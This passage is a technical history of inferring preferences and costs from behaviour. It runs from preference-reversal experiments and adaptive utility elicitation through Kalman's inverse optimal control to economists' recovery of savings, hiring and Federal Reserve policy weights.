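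Later theorists brought in other evidence. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the event they are betting on. The amount the husband would pay for a better surgeon, and how it changes with the sums bet on the operation, can help show what money is worth to him in each state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, finds that the bets of someone with such influence can still fit Savage's framework, so an observer would need other evidence of the influence. Edi Karni and others proposed asking people what they would choose if the probabilities had stated values, which is again a question about imagined circumstances. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility vary with events, accept that choices then fit many sets of probabilities, and use an economic argument to select one.

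### Bets that people rank in two ways

The theory so far assumes that the answers are sound. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this assumption with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was riskier, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately. Under expected utility, someone who owns both bets must set a higher minimum selling price on the one she prefers.

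| Experiment | People in the analysis | Price asked for | Priced the risky bet higher after choosing the safe one | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the risky one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real payouts | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet. Carelessness would not produce this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model in which each person has one true ranking and sometimes misreports it, and the best-fitting version implied that both kinds of reversal should be equally common, which they were not. Buying prices are a weaker test of expected utility theory, because paying for a bet changes what its prizes are worth, so the theory allows some reversals. Yet reversals were less common with buying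 prices than with selling prices, where the theory allows none.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also kept a transcript of an interview with one student. Three times he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, yet he priced the safer bet at 400 each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the same trades could then be repeated.

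The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversals would disappear under proper economic conditions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid one group a flat fee and another according to the result of one randomly selected decision. People who had chosen the safe bet priced the risky one higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group with money at stake. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern in an experiment with casino gamblers in Las Vegas. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found reversals in the first round of an auction, but after five rounds bids generally agreed with choices. Repetition in a market may therefore remove the inconsistency, but a decision such as choosing an airport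 site offers no such repetition.

Analysts used prices and probabilities interchangeably to measure utility, so their utility curves had the same weakness. The indifference equation has four numbers: the sure amount, the better prize, the worse prize and the probability of the better prize. An analyst can fix any three and ask for the fourth. When the analyst asked the commuter what probability would make the gamble as good as a sure 20 minutes, she said 0.8. If he had fixed the probability at 0.8 and asked for the sure time, she should have said 20 minutes.

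Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, re-examined 28 published utility curves. Seventeen came from studies that asked people what sure amount they would value as much as a given gamble. Of these, 16 implied a taste for risk below the person's target and 13 implied an aversion to risk above it. The other 11 came from studies that asked what probability of winning would make a gamble as good as a given sure amount. These showed the reverse pattern, with 9 implying risk aversion below the target and 8 a taste for risk above it. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The journal version, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), reports experiments in which asking for sure amounts generally made people look more willing to take risks than asking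 for probabilities did. *Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989), however, reports that the direction of the bias changed with the probabilities and prizes in the question, and with any starting figure the experimenter suggested. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed a utility curve to be rescaled and shifted, but neither change can turn a risk-averse curve into a risk-seeking one, so this ambiguity goes beyond the one they allowed.

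### Preferences made by the question

Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of how people price and choose bets makes it harder to believe that people have a true utility and report it badly. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually too little, which inflates the price of the risky bet. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In the second experiment, increasing the risky bet's prize relative to the safe bet's raised the price people put on the risky bet but didn't affect how often they chose it. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

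If neither perspective is the true one, there may be no utility for the analyst to uncover. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out a preference only when asked for it, using methods that depend on the question. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared this to the baseball umpire who says pitches are neither balls nor strikes until he calls them. On this view, more data of the same kind will make an estimate more precise but no less dependent on the form of the question. The same applies to the comparisons between answers that developers now collect to train language models.

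Practising analysts could reasonably reply that they never took the first answer as final. An analyst measures the same utility by several methods, shows the client where the results conflict, and asks her to think again. The aim is a utility function she will stand by after reflection, even if it did not exist before the interview. Lichtenstein and Slovic's own interviews give this approach some support. Of the 11 people they challenged about their reversals, 6 changed an answer after a little persuasion, and 3 more did so after seeing how they could lose points indefinitely. The other 2 said that their original answers were how they really felt. But the interviewers had pressed harder and harder for a change, so some of the revisions may reflect that pressure.

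Stable answers are weaker evidence of an existing preference than they seem. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* (1987) found that people's direct judgements about the outcomes of air pollution policies changed little over two weeks. The student in the transcript also gave stable answers, choosing the same bet three times and pricing it at 400 three times. The contradiction appeared only when someone compared his choices with his prices. Reflection can settle such a conflict if the client eventually prefers one answer for reasons she accepts. But if she would have settled on a different answer with a different analyst, the method has helped her decide without measuring a preference she already had.

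### Letting a computer choose the questions

Long interviews also tire people out, a problem AI researchers took up around 2000. Chajewska, Koller and Parr studied prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000). The available tests detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how each woman feels about the possible outcomes. The model had 108 outcomes, far too many for a full set of lottery questions.

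Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers, and finds the course of action that is best on average under it. For each lottery question it could ask, it calculates the *value of information*, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. It asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution, and repeats until the expected loss from stopping falls below a chosen threshold. A question about an outcome that can't affect the decision has no value, so the program never asks it.

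Chajewska and colleagues tested this on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. With a loose threshold, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its advice fell short of the best available by an average of 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). A stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to 0.015 or less. The worst single loss under the loose threshold was 0.28, which shows that a woman unlike the others can get poor advice from a program that stops early. The losses are measured against utilities from an earlier round of interviews, which are assumed to be correct, so any bias in how those interviewers asked their questions would not show up.

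The program looks only one question ahead, and Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that it can therefore stop asking too soon. Suppose a travel assistant must choose between a hotel the user values at 0.6 and a mystery tour that is equally likely to go to the coast or the mountains. She is equally likely to value each destination at 0.7 or 0.1, independently of the other, so the tour is worth 0.4 on average. If she says she loves the coast, the tour's value rises only to 0.55 and the hotel still wins, so a single question seems worthless. But a quarter of the time she loves both destinations, and the tour is then worth 0.7. Asking about both would gain 0.025 on average, which justifies the questions if the burden of asking them is smaller than that.

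Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a planning problem, a Markov decision process in which the system cannot observe the state directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The actions are questions, each with a penalty for the time and effort it takes, and final decisions, which end the process. Each type of question has a fixed rate of wrong answers. These error rates account for accidental mistakes, but preference reversals result from the form of the question, so a system could correct for them only if its designers had already modelled how each form affects the answer.

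A system can also learn from decisions people have already made, without asking them questions. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) proposed this in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, for decisions laid out as trees of choices and chance events. If a person picks one strategy over another, the expected utility of the first must be at least as high, which gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. The program combines these inequalities with a prior distribution to find which utility functions remain plausible. The paper assumes that the person maximises expected utility and that the observer knows the probabilities she assigns to events. Because the observer already knows her beliefs, the ambiguity in the husbands' case does not arise. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen later allowed for inconsistent choices. According to LessWrong's *Utility extraction*,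 their algorithms interpret such choices as random deviations from an underlying utility. Lichtenstein and Slovic had tested the same kind of explanation on their gamblers and rejected it.

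## Inverse optimal control, 1963 to 1994

An engineer who designs an automatic controller knows the rule it follows, but she may not know which goal, if any, it serves best. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion function or functions lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints on the system. Bellman had developed dynamic programming, which solves planning problems by working backwards from the end, and he and Kalaba solved the inverse problem in some simple cases.

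Histories usually start a year later, with Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). For example, *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits Kalman with introducing the subject. Kalman asked the same question about a narrower class of control systems and answered it completely.

By then engineers had computer programs that took a cost function and returned the best control law, but they often had no good way to choose the cost function. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, report that some designers tried one cost function after another until they got a controller they judged good. The real standard was then the designer's judgement, and the cost function was little more than a means of adjusting the controller. Kalman hoped that working backwards from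 control laws to cost functions would reveal what all optimal control laws have in common, and separate them from laws that are not optimal in any sense.

### Kalman's theorem

Without restrictions the question is trivial, because some cost makes any control law optimal, even one that lets the machine run out of control. Kalman made five assumptions. The machine obeys linear equations that do not change over time, and the control law is also linear and constant. The controller can measure every state variable. There is only one control, such as a single valve or rudder. The cost is quadratic, with constant weights. In symbols,

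dx/dt = Ax + Bu, u = −Kx, cost = ∫ (xᵀQx + ru²) dt,

where x lists the state variables, u is the control, and the integral runs over all future time without discounting. A and B describe the machine. K holds the *gains*, which set how strongly the control responds to each state variable. Q holds the weights on squares and products of the state variables, and the positive number r is the weight on control effort. Q must be non-negative, meaning that xᵀQx never falls below zero.

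Kalman's answer uses the *return difference*, a quantity from older control engineering. If an engineer cuts the wire that carries the controller's command and feeds a steady wave of size 1 and frequency ω into the machine's side of the cut, the wave passes through the machine, the sensors and the controller, and reaches the other side with a different size and timing. The return difference at that frequency is the wave sent minus the wave that comes back. It equals 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B, where i is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix.

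Engineers cared about this number because parts age and vary. If the machine's response at some frequency drifts by 1%, the response of the whole loop drifts by about 1% divided by the size of the return difference. Feedback shrinks the effect of the drift if that size is larger than 1 and magnifies it if smaller. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its return difference is at least 1 in size at every frequency, which means that its feedback never magnifies the effect of drift.

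In the early control work, engineers wanted to know which designs were worth having, not what anyone wished for. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, point out that this work did not use data on behaviour. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, expected the answers to help designers start from realistic cost functions. Debs and Athans (1968), in *On the Optimal Angular Velocity Control of Asymmetrical Space Vehicles*, used the inverse problem to design controllers that stop a spacecraft from tumbling.

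### A reactor with one state variable

Suppose a chemical reaction runs faster the hotter it gets. Let x be the reactor's temperature above its target and u the rate of heating, which is negative when the equipment cools. Then

dx/dt = ax + u, u = −kx, cost = ∫ (qx² + ru²) dt,

with a positive. The weight q penalises missing the target. The law is stable if k is larger than a, because cooling then outpaces the reaction.

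To find the best law for a given cost, suppose that the lowest achievable cost from temperature x is px². At each moment, the cost being paid plus the rate of change of px² must be zero under the best control and at least zero under any other. That sum is

qx² + ru² + 2px(ax + u),

which is smallest at u = −(p/r)x. The best gain is therefore k = p/r, and setting the smallest value to zero gives the *Riccati equation*

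q + 2ap − p²/r = 0.

A designer who knows q and r solves this for p and then gets k. The inverse problem starts from k. Putting p = rk into the equation gives

q/r = k² − 2ak.

In the table, a = 1. If an operator adds a constant command, the reactor settles some distance from its target. The last column gives the change in that distance if the heating and cooling equipment becomes 1% stronger.

| Gain k | q/r | Size of return difference at zero frequency | Change in distance from target |
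|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.3% |

A gain of 3 is optimal when the penalty for missing the target by one degree is three times the penalty for one unit of control. A gain of 1.5 is stable, but no non-negative q makes it optimal. With q at −0.75r, moving away from the target would lower the cost function, so letting the temperature run away would give the lowest value. The gain of 1.5 minimises that function only under a separate constraint that rules out a runaway.

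Kalman's test gives the same answer. The squared size of the return difference is

(ω² + (k − a)²) / (ω² + a²),

which is at least 1 at every frequency when (k − a)² ≥ a². For a stable law this means k ≥ 2a, the same condition as q/r ≥ 0. It has a practical meaning too. A reactor with a gain of 1.5 becomes unstable once its equipment loses a third of its strength, while any gain of 2 or more survives the loss of nearly half.

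The gain determines only the ratio of q to r, but this ambiguity is harmless because scaling both by the same positive factor doesn't change which controller is best. If a new catalyst raises a to 2, recovering the goal is clearly better than imitating the old controller. The ratio is enough to work out the best new gain, a + √(a² + q/r), which is about 4.6. Copying the old gain of 3 would keep the reactor stable, but its return difference would fall to 0.5 at zero frequency, so the controller would no longer be optimal for any allowed cost.

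### A tank with two state variables

A second state variable brings a less obvious ambiguity. Let x₁ be the height of the water in a tank above its target and x₂ the rate at which the water is rising. A motor turns the inlet valve and so changes x₂ at the rate u:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u.

Engineers call this system a double integrator. Suppose the control law is u = −(x₁ + 2x₂), with gains of 1 and 2, and r is fixed at 1. The return difference has size 1 + 1/ω², which is above 1 at every frequency, so by Kalman's theorem the law is optimal for some cost function.

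To find out what, write the lowest achievable cost as p₁x₁² + 2p₂x₁x₂ + p₃x₂². The best control is then u = −(p₂x₁ + p₃x₂), which gives p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 2 but contains no trace of p₁. The Riccati equation now fixes the weight on x₁² at p₂² = 1 and the weight on x₂² at p₃² − 2p₂ = 2. The off-diagonal entry of Q, call it s, equals 2 − p₁, so it is as free as p₁ is. The possible costs are

∫ (x₁² + 2s x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + u²) dt.

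The state-dependent part is non-negative when s² ≤ 2, so s can be anything from −√2 to √2, and all these costs lead to the same controller.

The free term, 2s x₁x₂, cannot affect behaviour because its total over the whole run is the same under every law worth considering. Since x₂ is the rate at which x₁ changes, the term is the rate of change of s x₁², and its total is s times the difference between the final and starting values of x₁². Every law worth considering eventually brings the water to its target, where x₁ is zero, so the total is −s times the starting value of x₁². If s is positive, the term adds to the cost while the water moves away from its target and subtracts the same amount as it comes back over the same distance.

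The next table gives the total cost under three control laws when the water starts one unit too high and is not moving.

| Gains on x₁ and x₂ | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

Changing s shifts every figure in a column by the same amount, so the differences between laws do not change. AI researchers later found the same freedom in Markov decision processes and called it potential shaping.

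This freedom is harmless only while the tank's dynamics stay the same. Suppose the tank starts to leak, and leaks faster when the water is higher, so that dx₁/dt = x₂ − 0.25x₁, where x₂ is now the part of the flow that the valve controls. The term 2s x₁x₂ then equals the rate of change of s x₁² plus 0.5s x₁², and the extra 0.5s x₁² changes the weight that the cost puts on the water's height. The best gains for the leaking tank are about 0.80 and 1.90 with s = 1, and about 0.38 and 1.66 with s = −1. An engineer who had inferred the cost from the old controller could not tell which pair to use, because the old controller is optimal under both costs. Skalse and Abate's warning about using an inferred reward in a new environment therefore applies even to a system this simple.

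The freedom also grows with the number of state variables. A law with n state variables and one control has n gains, but Q has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries. Even with r fixed, n(n − 1)/2 of them remain free within the limits of non-negativity. With six state variables, 15 of the 21 entries are free in this way.

### The cost function of a human operator

Engineers generally took little interest in people, but Obermayer and Muckler were an early exception. In a 1965 report for NASA, they took equations that other researchers had fitted to people steering simulated vehicles and asked what those people were optimising. In the simplest case they derived the reactor formula, with the sign of *a* reversed because their system was stable without control.

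They had too few equations to find every weight, so they set the weight on control to 1 and limited Q to squares, with no products of different state variables. They also ignored the operators' reaction delay, which did not fit Kalman's framework. In all eight cases from one set of experiments, at least one weight came out negative, as if the operator had preferred some kind of error to be larger.

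Restricting a cost to squared terms can by itself produce negative weights. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The cost (x₁ + x₃)² is never negative. Its middle term, 2x₁x₃, equals the rate of change of 2x₁x₂, minus 2x₂². An analyst who allows only squares would therefore report x₁² − 2x₂² + x₃², and might conclude that the driver likes speed.

Obermayer and Muckler thought the operators might still be optimising something, despite the negative weights. They suggested that the operators might have a cost that was not quadratic, such as one based on the absolute size of the error. They also noticed that the equations that gave negative weights left out the operator's response to some state variables. In one case they added a response to a missing variable and increased it until no weight was negative. This made the operator's behaviour consistent with a sensible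 goal, but only by assuming a response that nobody had measured. They also had little data, generally from one person per condition.

They knew that a good quadratic fit would not have settled the matter either. In 1958 S. Sherman had shown that, for signals with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the predictor with the smallest average squared error also minimises the average of any other symmetric penalty that grows with the error, so someone who hates large errors and someone who minds all errors in proportion to their size would make identical predictions. Economists such as Park later applied the inverse method to macroeconomic policy.

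### Several controls and other costs

Aircraft and factories have more than one control, so r becomes a matrix R that weights the effort spent on each control and on combinations of them. Brian Anderson and others extended Kalman's test to this case. If F(iω) is the matrix version of the return difference and F* its conjugate transpose, the condition given by Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, is

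F(iω)* R F(iω) ≥ R at every frequency,

where the inequality means that the left side minus the right is a non-negative matrix. To use this test, an engineer has to know R already. With one control she does not need to, because r appears on both sides and cancels.

Other researchers asked how much a control law reveals about the cost once it passes the test. Kreindler and Hedrick studied when two quadratic costs are equivalent in *On the Equivalence of Quadratic Loss Functions* (1970). For a fixed R, two state costs give the same law if they differ by the rate of change of some quadratic function of the state, and if the controls cannot directly affect that rate. The tank's free term has this form, with s x₁² as the function. The motor changes x₂ directly but x₁ only through x₂, so the rate of change of s x₁² contains no u.

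Jameson and Kreindler's *Inverse Problem of Linear Optimal Control* (1973) allowed the gains to vary over time and R to be unknown. It gave exact conditions for finding a positive R and a non-negative P, the matrix of coefficients in the lowest achievable cost. But Li, Yao and Hu's *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) points out that these conditions do not guarantee that Q is constant or non-negative. For the reactor, for example, P is rk, which is positive at a gain of 1.5 although the matching q is negative.

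Yokoyama had meanwhile studied machines with several controls, including some with nonlinear equations. He allowed the state's part of the cost to be any polynomial but kept the control's part quadratic. For a linear machine that its controls can steer to any state, he found that a linear control law can be optimal for a non-negative cost of this kind only if the state's part is also quadratic. This rules out higher-degree polynomial costs on the state, but only under his assumption that the control's part is quadratic.

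Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, dropped the restriction to quadratic costs. He used dynamic programming to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral costs to give the same optimal feedback law, and recovered the earlier quadratic results as a special case. If the machine obeys dx/dt = f(x,u), one can construct many such pairs by taking any smooth function φ of the state and adding its rate of change, ∇φ(x)·f(x,u), to the cost. This preserves the ranking of the laws being compared as long as φ has the same final value under all of them.

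### Finding a cost by computer

By 1994 a computer could search for the cost directly. Boyd and colleagues look for matrices P, Q and R that satisfy

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) + KᵀRK + Q = 0 and BᵀP = RK,

with P and Q non-negative and R positive. The ordinary Riccati equation multiplies the unknown P by itself. Here the engineer knows K, so she can use it to replace one of the factors, and no unknown multiplies another. Afriat's inequalities for shoppers are linear for a similar reason.

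Boyd and colleagues also require the cost to penalise any motion that would not die away by itself. This excludes the reactor's borderline gain of 2, where q = 0 and a runaway with the controls switched off would have zero cost. The problem is then a set of *linear matrix inequalities*, which require matrices whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be non-negative. Algorithms developed in the late 1980s solve such problems efficiently. Unlike the frequency test, this method does not need R in advance.

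The computer either finds a suitable cost function or shows that none exists, but it does not remove the ambiguity. The average of any two solutions is also a solution, so a control law that is optimal for two different cost functions is optimal for infinitely many. Given the tank's controller, the computer could return any s between −√2 and √2, and a designer who wants a particular value has to supply another criterion.

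Cao and colleagues ask when the problem is *well posed*, meaning that its answer is unique, for a machine that runs for a fixed time. The cost then includes a penalty on the final state, and the best gains usually change as the deadline approaches, which gives the observer more information than constant gains would. The observer still needs a way to fix the overall scale of the weights.

If the observer knows Q and the terminal penalty but not R, she can recover R exactly when the rows of the gain matrix are linearly independent over the whole period. This fails if one control duplicates another. If she knows R and the terminal penalty, she can recover Q whenever the controls can steer the machine to any state. Earlier researchers had assumed that the controls could do this. Cao and colleagues show that when they cannot, several different Qs may fit, although requiring Q to be non-negative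 sometimes leaves only one.

The water in the tank may not have reached its target when the run stops at a deadline, so the free term leaves s times the final value of x₁². An observer can work out s from how the gains change only if she knows the terminal penalty. Otherwise, she can raise s and lower the terminal weight on x₁² by the same amount without changing the controller's behavior at any moment.

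## Economists use inverse control, 1969 to 1999

Growth economists can describe a country much as an engineer describes a reactor. The state is the stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and the control is how much people consume. Output they don't consume becomes new capital. In *On the Inverse Optimal Problem*, Kurz (1969) asked the engineers' question about this system, namely which utility functions would make a given savings rule optimal.

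### The utility behind a savings rule

Let x be capital, f(x) output after replacing worn-out capital, and c consumption. The country follows a rule c = φ(x). The task is to find a utility function h and a discount rate δ (the rate at which later utility shrinks) for which that rule maximises

∫ e^(−δt) h(c) dt, where dx/dt = f(x) − c.

If people give up a unit of consumption, the capital it becomes earns f′(x). Along the best path, the value of an extra unit of consumption, h′(c), must therefore fall at the rate f′(x) − δ, since otherwise people could gain by saving slightly more or slightly less. The rule already fixes how fast consumption changes, so

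h″(c)/h′(c) = −(f′(x) − δ) / (φ′(x)[f(x) − φ(x)]).

An observer who knows the rule and the production function knows every term on the right-hand side except δ. At the level of capital where growth stops, the denominator is zero, so the numerator must be zero too, which means that δ equals f′(x) there. Integrating then gives h up to scale and origin, just as choices among lotteries determine utility up to scale and origin in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

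Suppose that each year a country with capital x produces x^0.3, loses 6% of its capital to wear, and saves 20% of what it produces. The formula gives a discount rate of 3% and h′(c) = c⁻⁵, so doubling consumption makes an extra unit worth 1/32 as much. An observer who wrongly thinks the exponent is 0.4 will find the same h but a discount rate of 6%. If an observer has watched the country only while its capital was growing, a range of discount rates will fit, each with its own utility function.

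Chang (1988), in *The Inverse Optimal Problem*, solved the version with random shocks to growth. A solution exists for any production function with a finite slope at the origin, if the savings function starts at the origin, is steep at first and eventually flattens out. Chang also found that a familiar result fails in continuous time. In discrete-time models, people with logarithmic utility, for whom h′(c) = 1/c, can save a fixed share of output. The example without shocks also shows this failure, because h′(c) is c^(−1/s) when people save a share s, so 1/c would require them to save everything.

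### Weights for prices, interest rates and jobs

Governments also follow rules. Economists often assumed that a government minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from its targets, but they had no agreed way to choose the weights. Park (1973), in *Choice of Performance Index for the Optimal Control of Macroeconomic Systems*, proposed recovering the weights from the government's policy. The thesis drew on Kalman and his successors, and the first person Park thanked was Anthony Koo, who had published an empirical test of revealed preference theory ten years earlier.

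Park worked in discrete time and solved the case in which using the controls costs nothing. The idea is simple. If a policy keeps some combination of the misses at zero whatever happens, then no policy can do better on the square of that combination. In one example the government controls the money supply and cares about changes in prices, p, and in interest rates, r. Park's policy keeps r − 157p at zero, measured from where the economy settles. It is therefore optimal for the cost

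(r − 157p)² = 24,649p² − 314pr + r².

Park got the large weight on prices by designing a policy to bring price changes to zero and then working out weights to match. He had not observed a government that cared about prices. In a larger model that included unemployment, another policy designed for stable prices had a weight of 0.12 on prices and 1 on unemployment. As with the Mexico City airport, the sizes of the weights do not show priorities.

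Park also showed that several sets of weights generally fit the same policy. Critics had called the choice of weights arbitrary, and he replied that the choice matters less if the same policy is best under many sets of weights. That answer is fair only as long as the economy, unlike the leaking tank, does not change.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas gave economists a stronger reason to look for preferences in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Forecasters at the time fitted equations for consumption, investment and wages to past data, then changed the policy in the model and left the other equations unchanged. Lucas objected that those equations describe people's decision rules, which depend partly on the policy people expect. When the policy changes, the rules change too, so equations that fit past data perfectly can still give bad forecasts.

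In the savings example, suppose the government takes a quarter of the return on capital, after allowing for wear, and gives the money back in equal payments to everyone. A forecaster who knows only the old rule will predict that people keep saving 20% of output. But savers with a discount rate of 3% will let the capital stock shrink until capital earns 4% before tax and 3% after. They will then save only 18% of output, which is enough to replace the capital that wears out.

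This argument assumes that the discount rate and the utility function stay the same when the tax arrives. Lucas's followers hoped that tastes and technology were stable in this sense, but the critique does not prove that they are. Some forecasts can also be made without knowing preferences. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in a broad family of linear models, an economist can predict the effects of a different policy rule if she knows how the economy responds to surprise changes in policy and to news of future ones. She still has to supply a goal to find the best rule.

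### Recovering a firm's costs from its hiring

Thomas Sargent acted on the critique in *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules under Rational Expectations* (1978). He used American data on employment, overtime and real wages to estimate the costs that firms face when they hire. A simplified version of his model has one kind of labour. Let n be employment and w the real wage, both measured from their normal levels. Each period the firm's profit includes

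−(b/2)n² − wn − (d/2)(n − last period's n)²,

where b measures how quickly extra workers become less useful and d how costly it is to change the size of the workforce. Because changing it is costly, the firm has to think about future wages as well as today's. If a share ρ of any wage rise lasts into the next period, the firm's best rule is

n = λ × (last period's n) − kw, with k = (λ/d)/(1 − γλρ).

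Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on b, d and γ. With γ = 0.95, d = 1 and b = 0.06, λ is 0.8. If 90% of a wage rise persists, k is about 2.5. If a new policy makes wage rises fade so that only 20% persists, k drops to about 0.9, although nothing about the firm has changed. An economist who had fitted only the hiring rule would expect nearly three times the true response.

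Sargent's method runs this calculation backwards. The economist estimates ρ from wages and estimates λ and k from hiring. If she assumes a value for γ, she can solve for d and b. Once the model includes overtime and longer lags, it has more equations than unknowns, so the data can also contradict it. Sargent found moderate support for the view that wage and employment figures reflected firms' demand for labour.

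The calculation depends on *rational expectations*, the assumption that firms' forecasts are right on average given what they know. Suppose firms believe that 20% of a wage rise will persist, when in fact 90% will. If the economist sees a k of 2.5 and assumes that the firms' forecasts are correct, she will infer that d is 1, when it is really about 0.37. This is the same ambiguity between beliefs and values as with Aumann's two husbands. Assuming rational expectations resolves it without any evidence about what the firms believe.

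In *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models* (1980), Lars Hansen and Sargent gave general formulas for models of this kind. Taken literally, an optimal rule leaves no room for error, so one month of hiring that departed from it would refute the model. Hansen and Sargent therefore assumed that a firm knows things the economist does not, and that what looks like an error is a response to something she cannot see. John Rust later made a similar assumption for people choosing among a few distinct actions. The assumption makes estimation possible, but it also means that the economist counts every departure from the rule as good judgement, even if it was a mistake.

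### What did the Federal Reserve want?

Salemi (1995) combined terms from economics and engineering in the title and subtitle of a study of American monetary policy. *Revealed Preference of the Federal Reserve* applied what its subtitle calls "inverse-control theory" to data from 1947 to 1992 to examine how close the central bank's policy had been to an optimal one.

Salemi began with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each of several economic series from the recent past of all of them. One equation, the Federal Reserve's policy rule, described changes in either the interest rate or the money stock. Salemi required the rule's coefficients to solve a Riccati equation for some set of weights on stabilising output, inflation, interest rates and money growth. For any trial weights, a computer can solve the Riccati equation, find the best rule and measure how well it fits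 the data. The estimated weights are those that fit best. Salemi found evidence that policy was optimal within distinct regimes, which are periods with their own weights.

In *The Policy Preferences of the U.S. Federal Reserve*, Dennis (2004) estimated an unrestricted policy rule with ten coefficients for 1982 to 2000. If policy is optimal, three numbers determine all ten: an inflation target and the weights on output and on smooth interest rates, relative to a weight of 1 on inflation. That leaves seven restrictions that the data could violate. Dennis rejected optimal policy at the 5% significance level but not at the 1% level.

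Splitting a long period into two regimes would leave seven restrictions in each, so the data could still contradict a claim that policy was optimal within each regime. But the split drops the requirement that goals stay the same across regimes, and it leaves less data in each for detecting policy that was not optimal. A researcher who searches for the dates that give the best fit will also find apparent changes of goal even if there were none, unless the test allows for the search. Salemi considered whether the regimes matched changes of chairman, which would support the dates with evidence from outside the fitted equations. But if goals change with the chairman, weights estimated under one are a poor basis for predicting what the next will do.

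Ozlale (2002), in *Price Stability vs. Output Stability*, reported results similar to Salemi's. For the whole period from 1970 to 1999, the estimated weights were 0.39 on inflation, 0.26 on output and 0.35 on smooth interest rates. They shifted towards inflation when Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979 and showed no significant break when Alan Greenspan took over in 1987. *The Feds Monetary Policy Rule* found a change after 1980 that was large in economic terms but not statistically significant. Salemi (2006), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation and Inverse Control*, used a model in which people look ahead and again found two regimes, with far more weight on inflation after 1980, but this time found that better policies had been available in both regimes.

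The direction of the change is therefore fairly robust, but the weights themselves are not. Carlo Favero and Riccardo Rovelli used a similar model of the economy to those of Ozlale and Dennis, and the three studies still disagree widely. These are the figures that Dennis compares, again relative to a weight of 1 on inflation:

| Study | Weight on output | Weight on smooth interest rates |
|---|---|---|
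| Favero and Rovelli | 0.00125 | 0.0085 |
| Ozlale | 0.488 | 0.837 |
| Dennis | 2.941 | 4.517 |

Favero and Rovelli assumed the Federal Reserve looks only four quarters ahead, while Dennis and Ozlale assumed it looks ahead forever. Ozlale also measured output differently from Dennis. Changing only the discount factor, from Dennis's 0.99 per quarter to 0.95, cut his weight on output from 2.94 to 1.16.

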